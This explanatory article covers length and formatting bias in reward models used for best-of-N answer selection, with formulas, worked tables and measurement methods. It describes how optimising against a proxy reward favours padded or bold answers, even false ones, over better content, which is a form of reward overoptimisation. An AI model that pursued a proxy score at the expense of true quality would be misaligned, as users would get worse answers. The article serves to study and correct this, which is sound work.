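# Correcting length and style bias when a reward model picks the best of several answers

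## Why choosing by reward score favours long and formatted answers

A language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so running it twice on the same prompt usually gives different answers. Developers make use of this by generating several answers and keeping one. To choose without a human reader, they use a reward model, which is trained on human or AI preferences to give each answer a single score.

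A reward model's score is an imperfect measure of what people want from an answer. Many reward models score long answers, and answers full of headings, lists and bold text, higher than their content warrants. Picking the highest-scoring answer therefore tends to favour long, heavily formatted ones, and this tendency grows with the number of answers to choose from. Several selection rules are designed to counter this without retraining the reward model or the model that writes the answers.

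The reference model is the language model that writes the drafts, and the candidates are its drafts for one prompt. True quality is what the selection is meant to maximise, such as correctness or considered human preference. The proxy reward is the reward model's score.

### What a reward score means

Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, links such choices to scores. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that y₁ beats y₂ is

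P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no probability. Training therefore determines the scores only up to an added constant, which can differ between prompts because the two answers in a comparison share a prompt. A score of 4.5 means nothing by itself, and it doesn't necessarily indicate a better answer than a score of 3 on a different prompt. This doesn't affect a choice among answers to the same prompt, but it does affect statistics that pool answers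 from many prompts, which are a common way to measure length bias.

The bias starts in the comparisons used to train the reward model. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that the preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of test pairs from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. A program that only counted characters would do better than chance on such data. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, describe length as a confounder because annotators tend to prefer longer answers, and longer answers also tend to contain more real content. A reward model can therefore learn to favour length and still do well on held-out comparisons. When they scored 4,000 outputs with an ordinary reward model, reward rose strongly with length.

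Length bias is a change in reward caused by length while true quality stays fixed, and style bias is the same effect for formatting. A preference for longer answers is not always an error, because some questions need them. *BiasReducer* (2026) defines length bias as a preference for longer or shorter responses independent of quality, so the bias can also favour short answers.

### Best-of-N

The simplest selection rule is best-of-N. Draw N candidates independently from the reference model, score each, and return the one with the highest score:

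y* = the yᵢ with the largest r(x, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, N.

With N = 1, best-of-N is ordinary sampling. A larger N raises the expected reward but requires generating more answers. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) starts from this trade-off.

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One is short and correct. The other is longer, uses bold text and invents an "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX scored the false answer at −3.0312 and the correct one at −3.0468. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap gives the false answer a 50.4% probability of being preferred, which is nearly even, but best-of-N would still return it every time it chose between these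 two answers.

To say how hard best-of-N selects, researchers usually give the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the selected answers and the reference model. This is the average, over selected answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable selection has made them. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For years papers used the formula log N − (N−1)/N as if it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound:

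KL(best-of-N ‖ reference model) ≤ log N − (N−1)/N.

The formula for the divergence comes from ranking all possible answers by reward, with u, between 0 and 1, as an answer's position in that ranking. For a random candidate, u is uniform. For the best of N, it has density N·u^(N−1), because the other N−1 candidates must all fall below it. The divergence between these two distributions is log N + (N−1)·E[log u]. Since E[log u] = −1/N, this equals log N − (N−1)/N. The result is exact if no two answers ever tie, but language models can produce the same answer more than once, which lowers the true divergence. In an extreme example from Beirami and colleagues, the model has only two equally likely outputs, so the divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is close when N is modest and answers are long enough that each exact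 text is very improbable.

Selection can move the answers at most 0.64 nats away from the reference model with 4 candidates, 1.84 with 16 and 3.17 with 64. This bound is the same whether the move is towards correctness or towards padding.

### More selection, then worse answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this danger in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. A model used this way, as a stand-in for true quality, is called a gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

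The proxy score went on rising with N. The gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score under best-of-N by

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α gives the initial gain and β the rate at which it spoils. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). They had chosen this form on data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it held. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger reference model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

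Overoptimisation occurs when true quality falls while the proxy reward still rises. The original experiment dates from the GPT-3 era, and its small proxies were easy to exploit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates on each of 128 prompts. The peak gold score grew very slowly, in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. More preference data raises the peak and moves it to a larger number of candidates, but is unlikely to remove it.

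The number of candidates at which best-of-N starts to do harm depends on the proxy. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Dubois and colleagues that best-of-N got worse beyond 16 candidates when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, roughly the rate at which real annotators disagree. In the paper's own tests with 128 candidates, one small proxy had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the gold reward model on prompts about harmlessness. According to the gold model, a randomly drawn candidate beat that proxy's choice 52.7% of the time, so selecting with it was slightly worse than picking at random.

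### How selection amplifies a small bias

These experiments treat the proxy's errors as one lump. For length alone, the effect of selection has a simple formula.

Take the candidates for one prompt and suppose that reward and length follow a joint normal distribution. Let σ be the standard deviation of the candidates' lengths. Let ρ be the within-prompt correlation, meaning the correlation of reward with length among candidates for the same prompt. A candidate whose reward lies z standard deviations above the prompt's average is then, on average, ρ·σ·z tokens longer than the typical candidate. Best-of-N looks only at reward, and the winner's reward lies on average m(N) standard deviations above the mean, where m(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. So the selected answer is longer than a random candidate by

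extra length = ρ · σ · m(N).

With ρ = 0.3 and σ = 100 tokens the formula gives these values:

| N | m(N) | Extra length (tokens) | Bound on KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 31 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 53 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 70 | 3.17 |

Only the number of candidates changes between rows, not the reward model, and the extra length more than doubles. Growth slows after that because m(N) increases roughly as √(2 log N). At 1,000 candidates, m(N) is about 3.24 and the extra length is about 97 tokens. If ρ is negative, as with some recent reward models that penalise verbosity, the same calculation gives shorter selected answers.

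Aouad and colleagues prove that selection with a KL divergence of K nats cannot raise the average of a normally distributed reward by more than √(2K) standard deviations. The same argument applies to length. At N = 16 the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, and best-of-N comes close to it for whatever the reward model scores. If the model scored only length, selection would raise average length by 1.77 standard deviations.

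True quality may justify some of the extra length. If true quality has a correlation of 0.1 with length among the candidates, a perfect judge choosing from 16 would also pick answers about 18 tokens longer than average. Only the other 35 of the 53 tokens would be drift, the extra length that true quality does not justify. Evaluators make a similar separation when they report a length-controlled win rate, which is a win rate with the estimated effect of length removed.

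If the proxy reward is true quality plus a term for length, and the two are unrelated among the candidates, the bias lowers the quality of the selected answer surprisingly little. At ρ = 0.3, that answer still gets √(1 − 0.3²), or about 95%, of the quality gain that an unbiased score would have brought. Gao and colleagues derive a similar result for a proxy with normally distributed noise: true quality rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls. Their gold scores did fall, so they concluded that something other than such noise must be involved.

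One possible cause is that the relation between length and quality is curved. Extra words usually improve a very short answer but worsen a very long one. The joint-normal model assumes linear relations, so it cannot represent this reversal. It can also misjudge the drift itself. Zhao and colleagues fitted the relation between length and reward with a small neural network and found a steep rise for short answers, a flat stretch for longer ones and in some cases a slight decline for the longest. So ρ may be close to zero when all the candidates are long and well above its average when they are short. The formula is best treated as a first estimate for one kind of prompt at a time.

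### A worked example with five answers

In a hypothetical example of length bias, a prompt has five candidate answers, A to E, and true quality peaks at a medium length. The reward model measures quality perfectly but adds 0.005 points for every token.

| Answer | Length (tokens) | True quality | Added for length | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| B | 120 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 2.60 |
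| C | 200 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| D | 350 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 4.25 |
| E | 600 | 1.5 | 3.00 | 4.50 |

Best-of-N returns E. The best answer is C, which is a third as long and has twice the true quality. E is also worse than a random pick would be on average, since the mean true quality of the five answers is 2.0. Across the five, length has a correlation of 0.82 with proxy reward but only 0.04 with true quality. The 0.82 is far higher than the 0.3 used above, and the five answers were hand-picked to exaggerate the problem.

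C would win with a bonus below about 0.0033 points per token, D with one between that and 0.004, and E with one above 0.004.

The same five answers also reproduce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Suppose only k of the five are available, with every subset of that size equally likely, and best-of-N chooses among those k:

| Candidates available | Average length chosen | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
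|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 264 | 3.32 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 397 | 4.14 | 2.15 |
| 3 | 485 | 4.38 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 550 | 4.45 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 600 | 4.50 | 1.50 |

A second candidate helps because it often keeps answer A from being chosen. From the third on, each extra candidate mainly raises the chance that the pool includes E. Proxy reward improves in every row, so someone watching only that score would see no reason to stop adding candidates.

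### How strong the length effect is in practice

A ρ of 0.3 is in the range that recent work reports. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports overall rank correlations between reward and length of 0.27 to 0.37 for reward models that had supposedly been trained to have no length bias. These overall correlations are only a rough guide to ρ because they mix differences between candidates with differences between prompts. A hard question may draw both long answers and high scores, but this doesn't affect which of its candidates wins.

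Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured the preference for length more directly in *PiKa*, where they built a synthetic training set by a form of best-of-N. GPT-4o wrote the candidates and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model, scored them. Across 5,000 prompts with five candidates each, the highest-scored answers averaged 5,343 characters and the lowest-scored 4,969, a difference of 7.5%. The longest candidate scored highest on 30.8% of prompts, and the overall correlation between length and reward was 0.31. The researchers concluded that length is not the dominant factor in the reward model's decisions.

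That conclusion is reasonable but incomplete. A correlation of 0.31 between length and reward leaves about 90% of the variation in reward to other factors. But the longest of five candidates won 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if length played no part. Under the joint-normal model, that win rate corresponds to a within-prompt correlation of roughly 0.28, so the pooled figure of 0.31 was not misleading, at least in this dataset.

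The 7.5% is the difference in length between the top and bottom candidates, but the extra length under best-of-N is the difference between the top candidate and the average. If the distribution is symmetric, that is half as much, about 187 characters or a little under 4%. The effect is larger with more than five candidates. For N = 64, with the same correlation and spread, the formula gives about 380 characters, or 7% above the average. These effects are modest for answers of some 1,300 tokens, and part of the extra length may be justified. But they come from a strong reward model and from candidates of similar length, with an implied standard deviation of only about 11% of the mean. If the same model answers a prompt with both one-line replies and full essays, σ is much larger, and the drift grows in proportion.

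A finer check is to rank many candidates per prompt by reward and plot average length against rank. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) did this with 50 responses per prompt to compare retrained reward models. The plot requires no assumption of normality, and it would show whether the length effect flattens among the top few ranks, which are the ones best-of-N uses.

### Formatting

The formula applies to any feature that correlates with reward within a prompt, including the number of bold phrases or list items. The normal distribution fits such counts poorly, because many answers contain none. Suppose instead that all candidates for a prompt would get the same reward, except that each has a 10% chance of using bold text, which raises its reward slightly. Best-of-N then returns a bold answer whenever the pool contains one, which happens 34% of the time with 4 candidates, 81% with 16 and 99.9%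 with 64. The effect is weaker with real candidates because they differ in other ways, but a feature that is rare in the reference model's answers can still become usual in the selected ones.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and top-ranking reward models of the time strongly preferred answers with lists, links, bold text and emojis. Training data with less than 1% biased examples was enough to give a reward model a significant format bias. Best-of-N selection then easily exploited this bias, because changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its content.

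More recently, Shinoda and colleagues split RewardBench, a standard test set of answer pairs, by whether the better answer has more or less of some surface feature than its rival. The reward model FsfairX chose correctly in 95% of pairs when the better answer was longer and in 78% when it was shorter. The gap was similar for the number of paragraphs (93% against 76%) and exclamation marks (91% against 71%). For bold text the figures were 94% and 67%, though the second seems to rest on a handful of pairs, since every model tested scored either exactly two thirds or 100% there. Another reward model, GRM, had almost no gap for length but still had a 9-point gap for exclamation marks, so the absence of one bias is poor evidence that a model lacks the others.

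The same researchers used RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of right and wrong answers. FsfairX picked the better answer 88% of the time when that answer also had the richer style, but only 50% of the time, which is chance level, when the worse answer did. Even a 70-billion-parameter reward model that led RewardBench at the time fell from 93% to 52%. Pairwise accuracy doesn't directly predict how far best-of-N selection will drift towards richer style, because the drift also depends on how much the candidates differ in style. Still, a selector that does no better than chance when style and substance conflict will do badly on prompts where that conflict decides the outcome.

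Human votes lean the same way, but less strongly. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 comparisons from Compar:IA, a French public site where people judge answers from two models side by side. After adjustment for which model wrote the answer and for other formatting, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning. The figures for headers and lists were 9% and 7%. These are associations, and readers may well find a clearly laid-out answer more useful. Fitting each feature alone gave 22% for headers and 17% for lists, so more than half of each apparent effect reflected other formatting that tends to appear alongside it. Estimating each feature's bonus separately and subtracting them all from the reward would therefore take off too much.

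## How bias and lost quality are measured

A correction at selection time should reduce drift in length and style without lowering true quality, so testing one requires measuring both. Drift is easier to measure because a program can count tokens and bold phrases. True quality usually has to be estimated with a proxy, and the common proxies can hide part of the bias being studied.

### Gold reward models

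A gold reward model makes it practical to score every candidate. Researchers generally choose one much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains this choice by noting that human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture, and that a small proxy similarly cannot fully capture the preferences of a large gold model.

Testing many values of N doesn't require fresh candidates each time. Aouad and colleagues use an estimator that averages over all subsets of size N from one scored pool, which is also how the five-answer table above was computed. If the pool holds S candidates without ties, the one ranked k-th from the bottom by proxy reward wins in a random subset of N with probability

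C(k−1, N−1) / C(S, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each candidate's gold score by this probability and adding up gives the expected gold score under best-of-N.

In such an experiment, the gold score defines true quality, but it can mislead readers who take it for human judgement. If the gold model favours length, a proxy trained on its labels learns the same preference, and the longer answers count as an improvement. The experiment measures a loss only from the part of the proxy's length preference that exceeds the gold model's.

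If the gold model measured quality perfectly but added 0.003 points per token, it would still rank C first among the five hypothetical answers, so it would pass a test of picking the best answer. It would give E a score of 3.3, against an average of 2.79 for all five. When best-of-N returned E, the gold score would therefore show a gain of 0.51 points over a random pick. But E's true quality is 1.5, which is 0.5 points below the 2.0 expected from a random pick.

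*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested the ten highest-ranked Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench as of August 2024 and found marked length bias in eight. A high benchmark rank is therefore not enough to qualify a reward model as a gold standard for length experiments.

### The length-controlled win rate

A language model can also stand in for human judges. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model and gives the probability that the baseline's answer is worse. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage. Because the judge favours long answers, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

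They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, the predicted probability that m wins is

logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ·tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x ),

where logistic(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), Δ is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, and s is the standard deviation of Δ. The θ term captures the general difference between the two models. In the last term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψ values adjust for how much that difficulty matters to each model. The coefficient φ measures the effect of length. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so a huge difference in length counts hardly more than a large one.

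Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate:

100 × the average over x of logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x ).

If φ is 0.8 and the other two terms are zero, the regression predicts that m has a 65% chance of winning on an instruction where its answer is one standard deviation longer. Without the length term, the chance is 50%. As with an ordinary win rate, a model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of w into 100 − w.

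The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The p-value for this improvement is 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

The AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024 includes one system, Samba-CoE-v0.2, both with and without best-of-16 selection. Selection lengthened its average answer from 1,469 to 1,578 characters. It raised the raw win rate by 5.2 points, from 21.8% to 27.0%, and the length-controlled win rate by 3.9 points, from 27.6% to 31.5%. By this measure, most of the gain from selection remained after controlling for length.

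The weak point is the assumption that the length term removes no quality. The regression removes the effect of detail that the reader needed along with the effect of padding. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into desirability, which is independent of length and covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, which depends on length and is the amount of information in the answer. In controlled experiments, length affected the judge's preferences through information mass, so some of what the regression removes may be content.

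The measure can also be manipulated. Dubois and colleagues cut a GPT-4 model's outputs to a few characters, except for answers that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the bad results to shortness and predicted a high win rate at equal length, which raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%. The published version penalizes large values of the length coefficient φ, which reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%. A selection rule that returned very short answers to hard prompts could unintentionally inflate its score in the same way.

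### Gameability

Gameability is how much a model's win rate changes when it is told to be brief or detailed. Dubois and colleagues ran each model once with the normal prompt, once with a request for as much detail as possible, and once with a request to be as concise as possible while keeping all necessary information. They measured gameability as the normalised standard deviation of the three win rates, averaged over models.

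GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% when it was concise to 64.3% when it was verbose. Length control narrowed that range to 41.9% to 51.6%. Across models, gameability fell from about 25% to 10%.

The same test works for a reward model once the Bradley–Terry formula turns its scores into win rates. Huang and colleagues used this test and a set of 17 answer pairs designed to expose length bias to identify the eight biased models mentioned above. The two measures agreed closely. More gameable models tended to be less accurate on the 17 pairs, with a rank correlation of −0.88 between gameability and accuracy.

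Low gameability doesn't make an evaluator good, since one that gave every answer the same score would have a gameability of zero. A good evaluator may also have a gameability above zero, because a model told to be concise may leave out something useful and deserve a lower score. After length control, Mixtral's win rate ranged only from 23.0% to 23.7% across the three prompts, but an older GPT-4's still ranged from 21.6% to 33.8%. The test can't distinguish whether this remaining variation comes from bias or from real differences between the answers.

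### Tasks with exact answers

Mathematics problems don't need a judge, since a program can compare the final answer with the known solution. *One Bias After Another* uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, in two tests. The first pairs a wrong answer (184 words on average) with a concise correct one (171) and with a padded version of that correct answer (477). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often in both pairings. In the second, a small Llama model wrote 64 solutions to each of 807 questions, and the researchers measured the share of selected solutions that were correct.

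Accuracy of this kind is the closest measure of true quality in these experiments, but it transfers poorly to open-ended writing. For the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the within-prompt correlation between reward and length was only 0.02 on GSM8K, but 0.13 on AlpacaEval's more general instructions. A reward model can therefore appear unbiased on arithmetic and still favour length in an essay. The researchers acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure directly where no program can check the answer.

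### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

The simplest way to check a reward model for length bias is to pool answers to many different prompts and correlate reward with length. Shen and colleagues plotted reward against length for their 4,000 pooled outputs and interpreted the upward trend as bias, arguing that length alone should not determine helpfulness. Huang and colleagues also pooled answers across prompts, using RewardBench, and found an average absolute rank correlation of 0.29 across 33 reward models.

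Two prompts with two answers each are enough to show the problem. The last column shows each score after subtracting the effect of length, which a straight line fitted to all four answers puts at about 0.0051 points per token.

| Prompt | Length (tokens) | Reward | Reward after pooled correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 1.1 | 0.85 |
| P | 100 | 1.0 | 0.49 |
| Q | 400 | 3.1 | 1.08 |
| Q | 500 | 3.0 | 0.47 |

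The shorter answer already wins on both prompts, even though the pooled correlation between length and reward is 0.97. The correlation is high because prompt Q has longer answers and higher scores than prompt P. This isn't evidence that best-of-N favors long answers, because best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt.

The pooled correction therefore moves scores in the wrong direction, widening the shorter answer's lead from 0.1 to 0.35 points on P and to 0.61 on Q. A better 500-token answer to Q with a reward of 3.5 would get a corrected score of 0.97 and lose to the 400-token answer, even though its uncorrected reward is 0.4 points higher. Subtracting each prompt's average length and average reward before fitting the line gives a slope of −0.0012 points per token, so the length effect within prompts has the opposite sign from the pooled slope.

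The same thing happens with real reward models. *One Bias After Another* tested five of them on AlpacaEval instructions, with 64 candidates per prompt. The average absolute correlation between length and score was 0.316 when pooled but only 0.10 within prompts. Huang and colleagues' correction, fitted to pooled data, cut the pooled figure to 0.037 but slightly raised the within-prompt figure to 0.116. For three of the five models, the correction turned a positive within-prompt correlation into a negative one. On GSM8K, four models had almost no length effect within questions, and the correction introduced a positive effect of 0.07 to 0.15. This is probably because harder questions draw longer solutions and lower scores, so a correction fitted to pooled data adds points for length.

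These within-prompt figures also lower the estimate of drift. With a correlation of 0.10 instead of the 0.3 used earlier, and the same standard deviation of 100 tokens, the formula gives 23 extra tokens at N = 64 instead of 70. But 0.10 is not a general value either, because the correlation varies from −0.06 to 0.17 across the five models, and one small language model wrote all the candidates.

The within-prompt correlation is calculated separately for each prompt and then averaged. The value for a single prompt is noisy, with a standard error of about 0.13 when there are 64 candidates and no true correlation. Averaging over 500 prompts reduces the standard error to less than 0.01. Opposite biases can still cancel in the signed average, for instance if the reward model favours long essays and short factual replies. Separate averages for each type of prompt would reveal this.

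### When a preference for length is a bias

Even a within-prompt correlation is not proof of bias, because observed candidates rarely differ in length alone, and the longer ones may be better.

*RATE* (2024) measures bias by rewriting answers. A language model rewrites an answer to change one attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. The method compares the two rewrites and ignores the original, because rewriting also makes incidental changes. In an example from the paper, the attribute was whether an answer starts with a vowel. The original started with a vowel, contained typing errors and had a reward of −7.6. The first rewrite removed the vowel and the second restored it, but both scored −5.6, so the vowel made no difference. The original scored lower because of its typing errors, which the rewriting had corrected. Comparing it with only the first rewrite would have wrongly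 attributed the 2-point difference to the vowel.

Applied to length, the method gave estimates so much smaller than the naive ones that the paper suggests length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. The evidence is too limited to support that conclusion for current best-of-N systems. It covers reward models from 2024 or earlier, and it depends on the rewriter changing length without changing content, which is difficult because a shorter version usually drops something. A rewriting test is still useful for deciding how much of the extra length under best-of-N is justified.

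Overcorrecting for length bias can make a reward model worse at predicting preferences, and the correlation between reward and length does not measure this loss. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Bu and colleagues with two ways of retraining reward models against length bias. Both lowered the correlation, but they also lowered overall accuracy in predicting preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

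### What human votes can settle

*What Wins a Vote?*, the preprint of 30 September 2026 on the Compar:IA votes, tests whether human votes are a good way to decide how much length and formatting readers really want. The researchers selected 137,293 French votes with a clear winner from the July 2026 release and reconstructed the text visible when each vote was cast.

They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model with added terms for presentation:

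P(A wins) = logistic( β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f·Δf ).

Here β is the remaining preference for each model, Δf is the difference between the two answers in feature f, in standard deviations, and γ_f is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. Including β controls for stable differences between models. Without it, the estimate for bold text was +29.1%. Models that write in different styles also differ in other ways, so pooling over models inflates the estimate, much as pooling over prompts does.

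On the 127,092 votes with all measurements available, the estimate for bold text was +20.4% when the model included only formatting. It fell to +11.0% once the researchers added length and language features. Both figures are for bold alone, not formatting as a whole, and they are changes in the odds of winning for each standard deviation of difference in bold text. In an otherwise even contest, +20.4% raises the chance of winning from 50% to 54.6%, and +11.0% raises it to 52.6%. The full model gives these estimates:

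| Feature | Change in odds per standard deviation | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headers | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Emoji | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Code blocks | +2.4% | 50.6% |
| Lists | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |

Vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words, which makes it nearly independent of total length. The estimate for length is less secure, because length overlaps with several other features and its coefficient shrinks when the model includes them. It also depends on how long the answers already are: an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among answers above the median. This fits the curved relation described earlier, in which extra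 words help short answers most.

The researchers caution that a longer answer may be more complete, so controlling for length can remove a real sign of quality. Controlling for formatting can do the same if better models organise their answers more clearly. Their data can't separate these explanations from a mere preference for long or bold text. Separating them would take an experiment that randomly varies presentation while keeping the content fixed.

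Adjusting the votes did not bring the ranking closer to independent tests of ability. The raw ranking of 38 models had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. These differences are within statistical error, so they don't show that adjustment does harm, but the lack of improvement weakens the case for treating a length-controlled score as the true one. Dubois and colleagues validated their score by its agreement with Chatbot Arena, whose voters may have their own length preference.

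## Dividing by length, length penalties and length caps

The simplest corrections for length need only a candidate's score and its length. A selection rule can divide the score by the length, subtract a fixed amount for every token, or discard candidates above a length limit. These rules take almost no compute, but whether they make sense depends on how the score is calculated.

### Scores that add up over tokens

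Division by length comes from machine translation. A translation model gives each word a probability, and the score of a whole translation is the sum of the logarithms:

s(y) = Σ log P(yₜ | source, earlier words).

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so adding words to a translation cannot raise its total log-probability. A four-word translation that averages −1.0 per word has a total of −4 and beats a ten-word translation that averages −0.6, whose total is −6. Dividing each total by the number of words puts the longer translation ahead.

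Machine translation systems can be biased towards short outputs, and this bias grows with stronger selection, just as length bias does under best-of-N. These systems use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step, so a wider beam searches harder for a high score. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) widened the beam of a Russian–English system from 10 to 1,000. The outputs shrank from 90% to 31% of the length of the human translations, and 37.3% of them were empty. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with the human translations, fell from 24.9 to 3.7. Dividing the model's scores by length raised BLEU to 25.3, and adding a tuned reward for every word raised it to 25.7.

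Google's translation system used a gentler form of division by length, dividing the total score for m words by ((5 + m)/6)^p. Setting p = 0 leaves the score unchanged, and setting p = 1 comes close to plain division by length for long outputs.

Dividing the score by length corrects the length of the output but doesn't fix other faults in the score. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) used exact search, which finds the highest-scoring of all possible translations. With division by length, the translations were roughly the right length, but their BLEU score was still lower than that of ordinary beam search with a width of 10.

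Direct preference optimisation (DPO) produces a score with the same additive form. It trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Comparing the trained model π with its starting point π_ref then gives an implicit reward:

r(x, y) = β Σ log [π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / π_ref(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)],

where β is a constant from training. A term is positive if training made that token more probable and negative if it made it less probable. The sum can therefore grow in either direction as the answer gets longer. Dividing by length gives the average change per token, and zero has a clear meaning, namely that the two models find the answer equally probable.

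That gives division a rationale, but it doesn't guarantee better results. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) trained a reward model on the 10% of preference pairs with the smallest gap in implicit reward between the preferred and the rejected answer. The model scored 75.9% on RewardBench. When they divided each answer's implicit reward by its length before taking the gap, the score fell to 74.2%, with a drop in all four of the benchmark's categories. They suggest that longer answers carry more information for training. Their task is related to reranking but differs from it, because they were selecting pairs that are hard to tell apart rather than the single best of N answers.

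### Dividing a reward model's score

An ordinary reward model's score is not a sum over tokens, and it has no fixed zero, so the result of dividing it by length depends on an arbitrary constant.

The table shows how much this matters for the five hypothetical answers from the first section. It gives each answer's score per 1,000 tokens with the original rewards and after subtracting 1 or 5 from every reward.

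| Answer | Length (tokens) | Reward | Reward / length | (Reward − 1) / length | (Reward − 5) / length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1.25 | **25.0** | 5.0 | −75.0 |
| B | 120 | 2.60 | 21.7 | 13.3 | −20.0 |
| C | 200 | 4.00 | 20.0 | **15.0** | −5.0 |
| D | 350 | 4.25 | 12.1 | 9.3 | −2.1 |
| E | 600 | 4.50 | 7.5 | 5.8 | **−0.8** |

Dividing the original rewards by length picks A, the shortest and worst answer. Subtracting 5 from every reward doesn't change any preference between answers, but dividing by length then picks E, the longest. Subtracting 1 instead happens to pick C, the best answer. B wins after subtracting 0.4 and D after subtracting 3.8, so any of the five answers can win, depending on the constant subtracted.

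Negative scores cause the jump to E. Dividing a negative number by a larger length brings it closer to zero, so the rule starts to favour long answers. Many real reward models give negative scores. FsfairX scored both answers about autumn leaves at around −3, so dividing by length would have favoured the longer, false one.

Subtracting the average reward of a prompt's candidates before dividing by length would remove the dependence on the constant. The rule would then favour short answers among candidates with above-average rewards and long answers among the rest. It returns C in this example, but the size of the correction would depend on how far each reward is above the average, which has no obvious connection to length bias.

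### The linear penalty

A linear penalty avoids the problem of the missing zero by subtracting instead of dividing:

score(y) = r(x, y) − α · length(y).

With a length penalty, adding a constant to every reward raises every score equally, so the choice doesn't change. The coefficient α is the number of reward points subtracted for each extra token or character. At 0.001 points per character, an answer that is 600 characters longer needs a reward 0.6 points higher to tie. If the two rewards are equal, this penalty lowers the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 35% under the Bradley–Terry formula.

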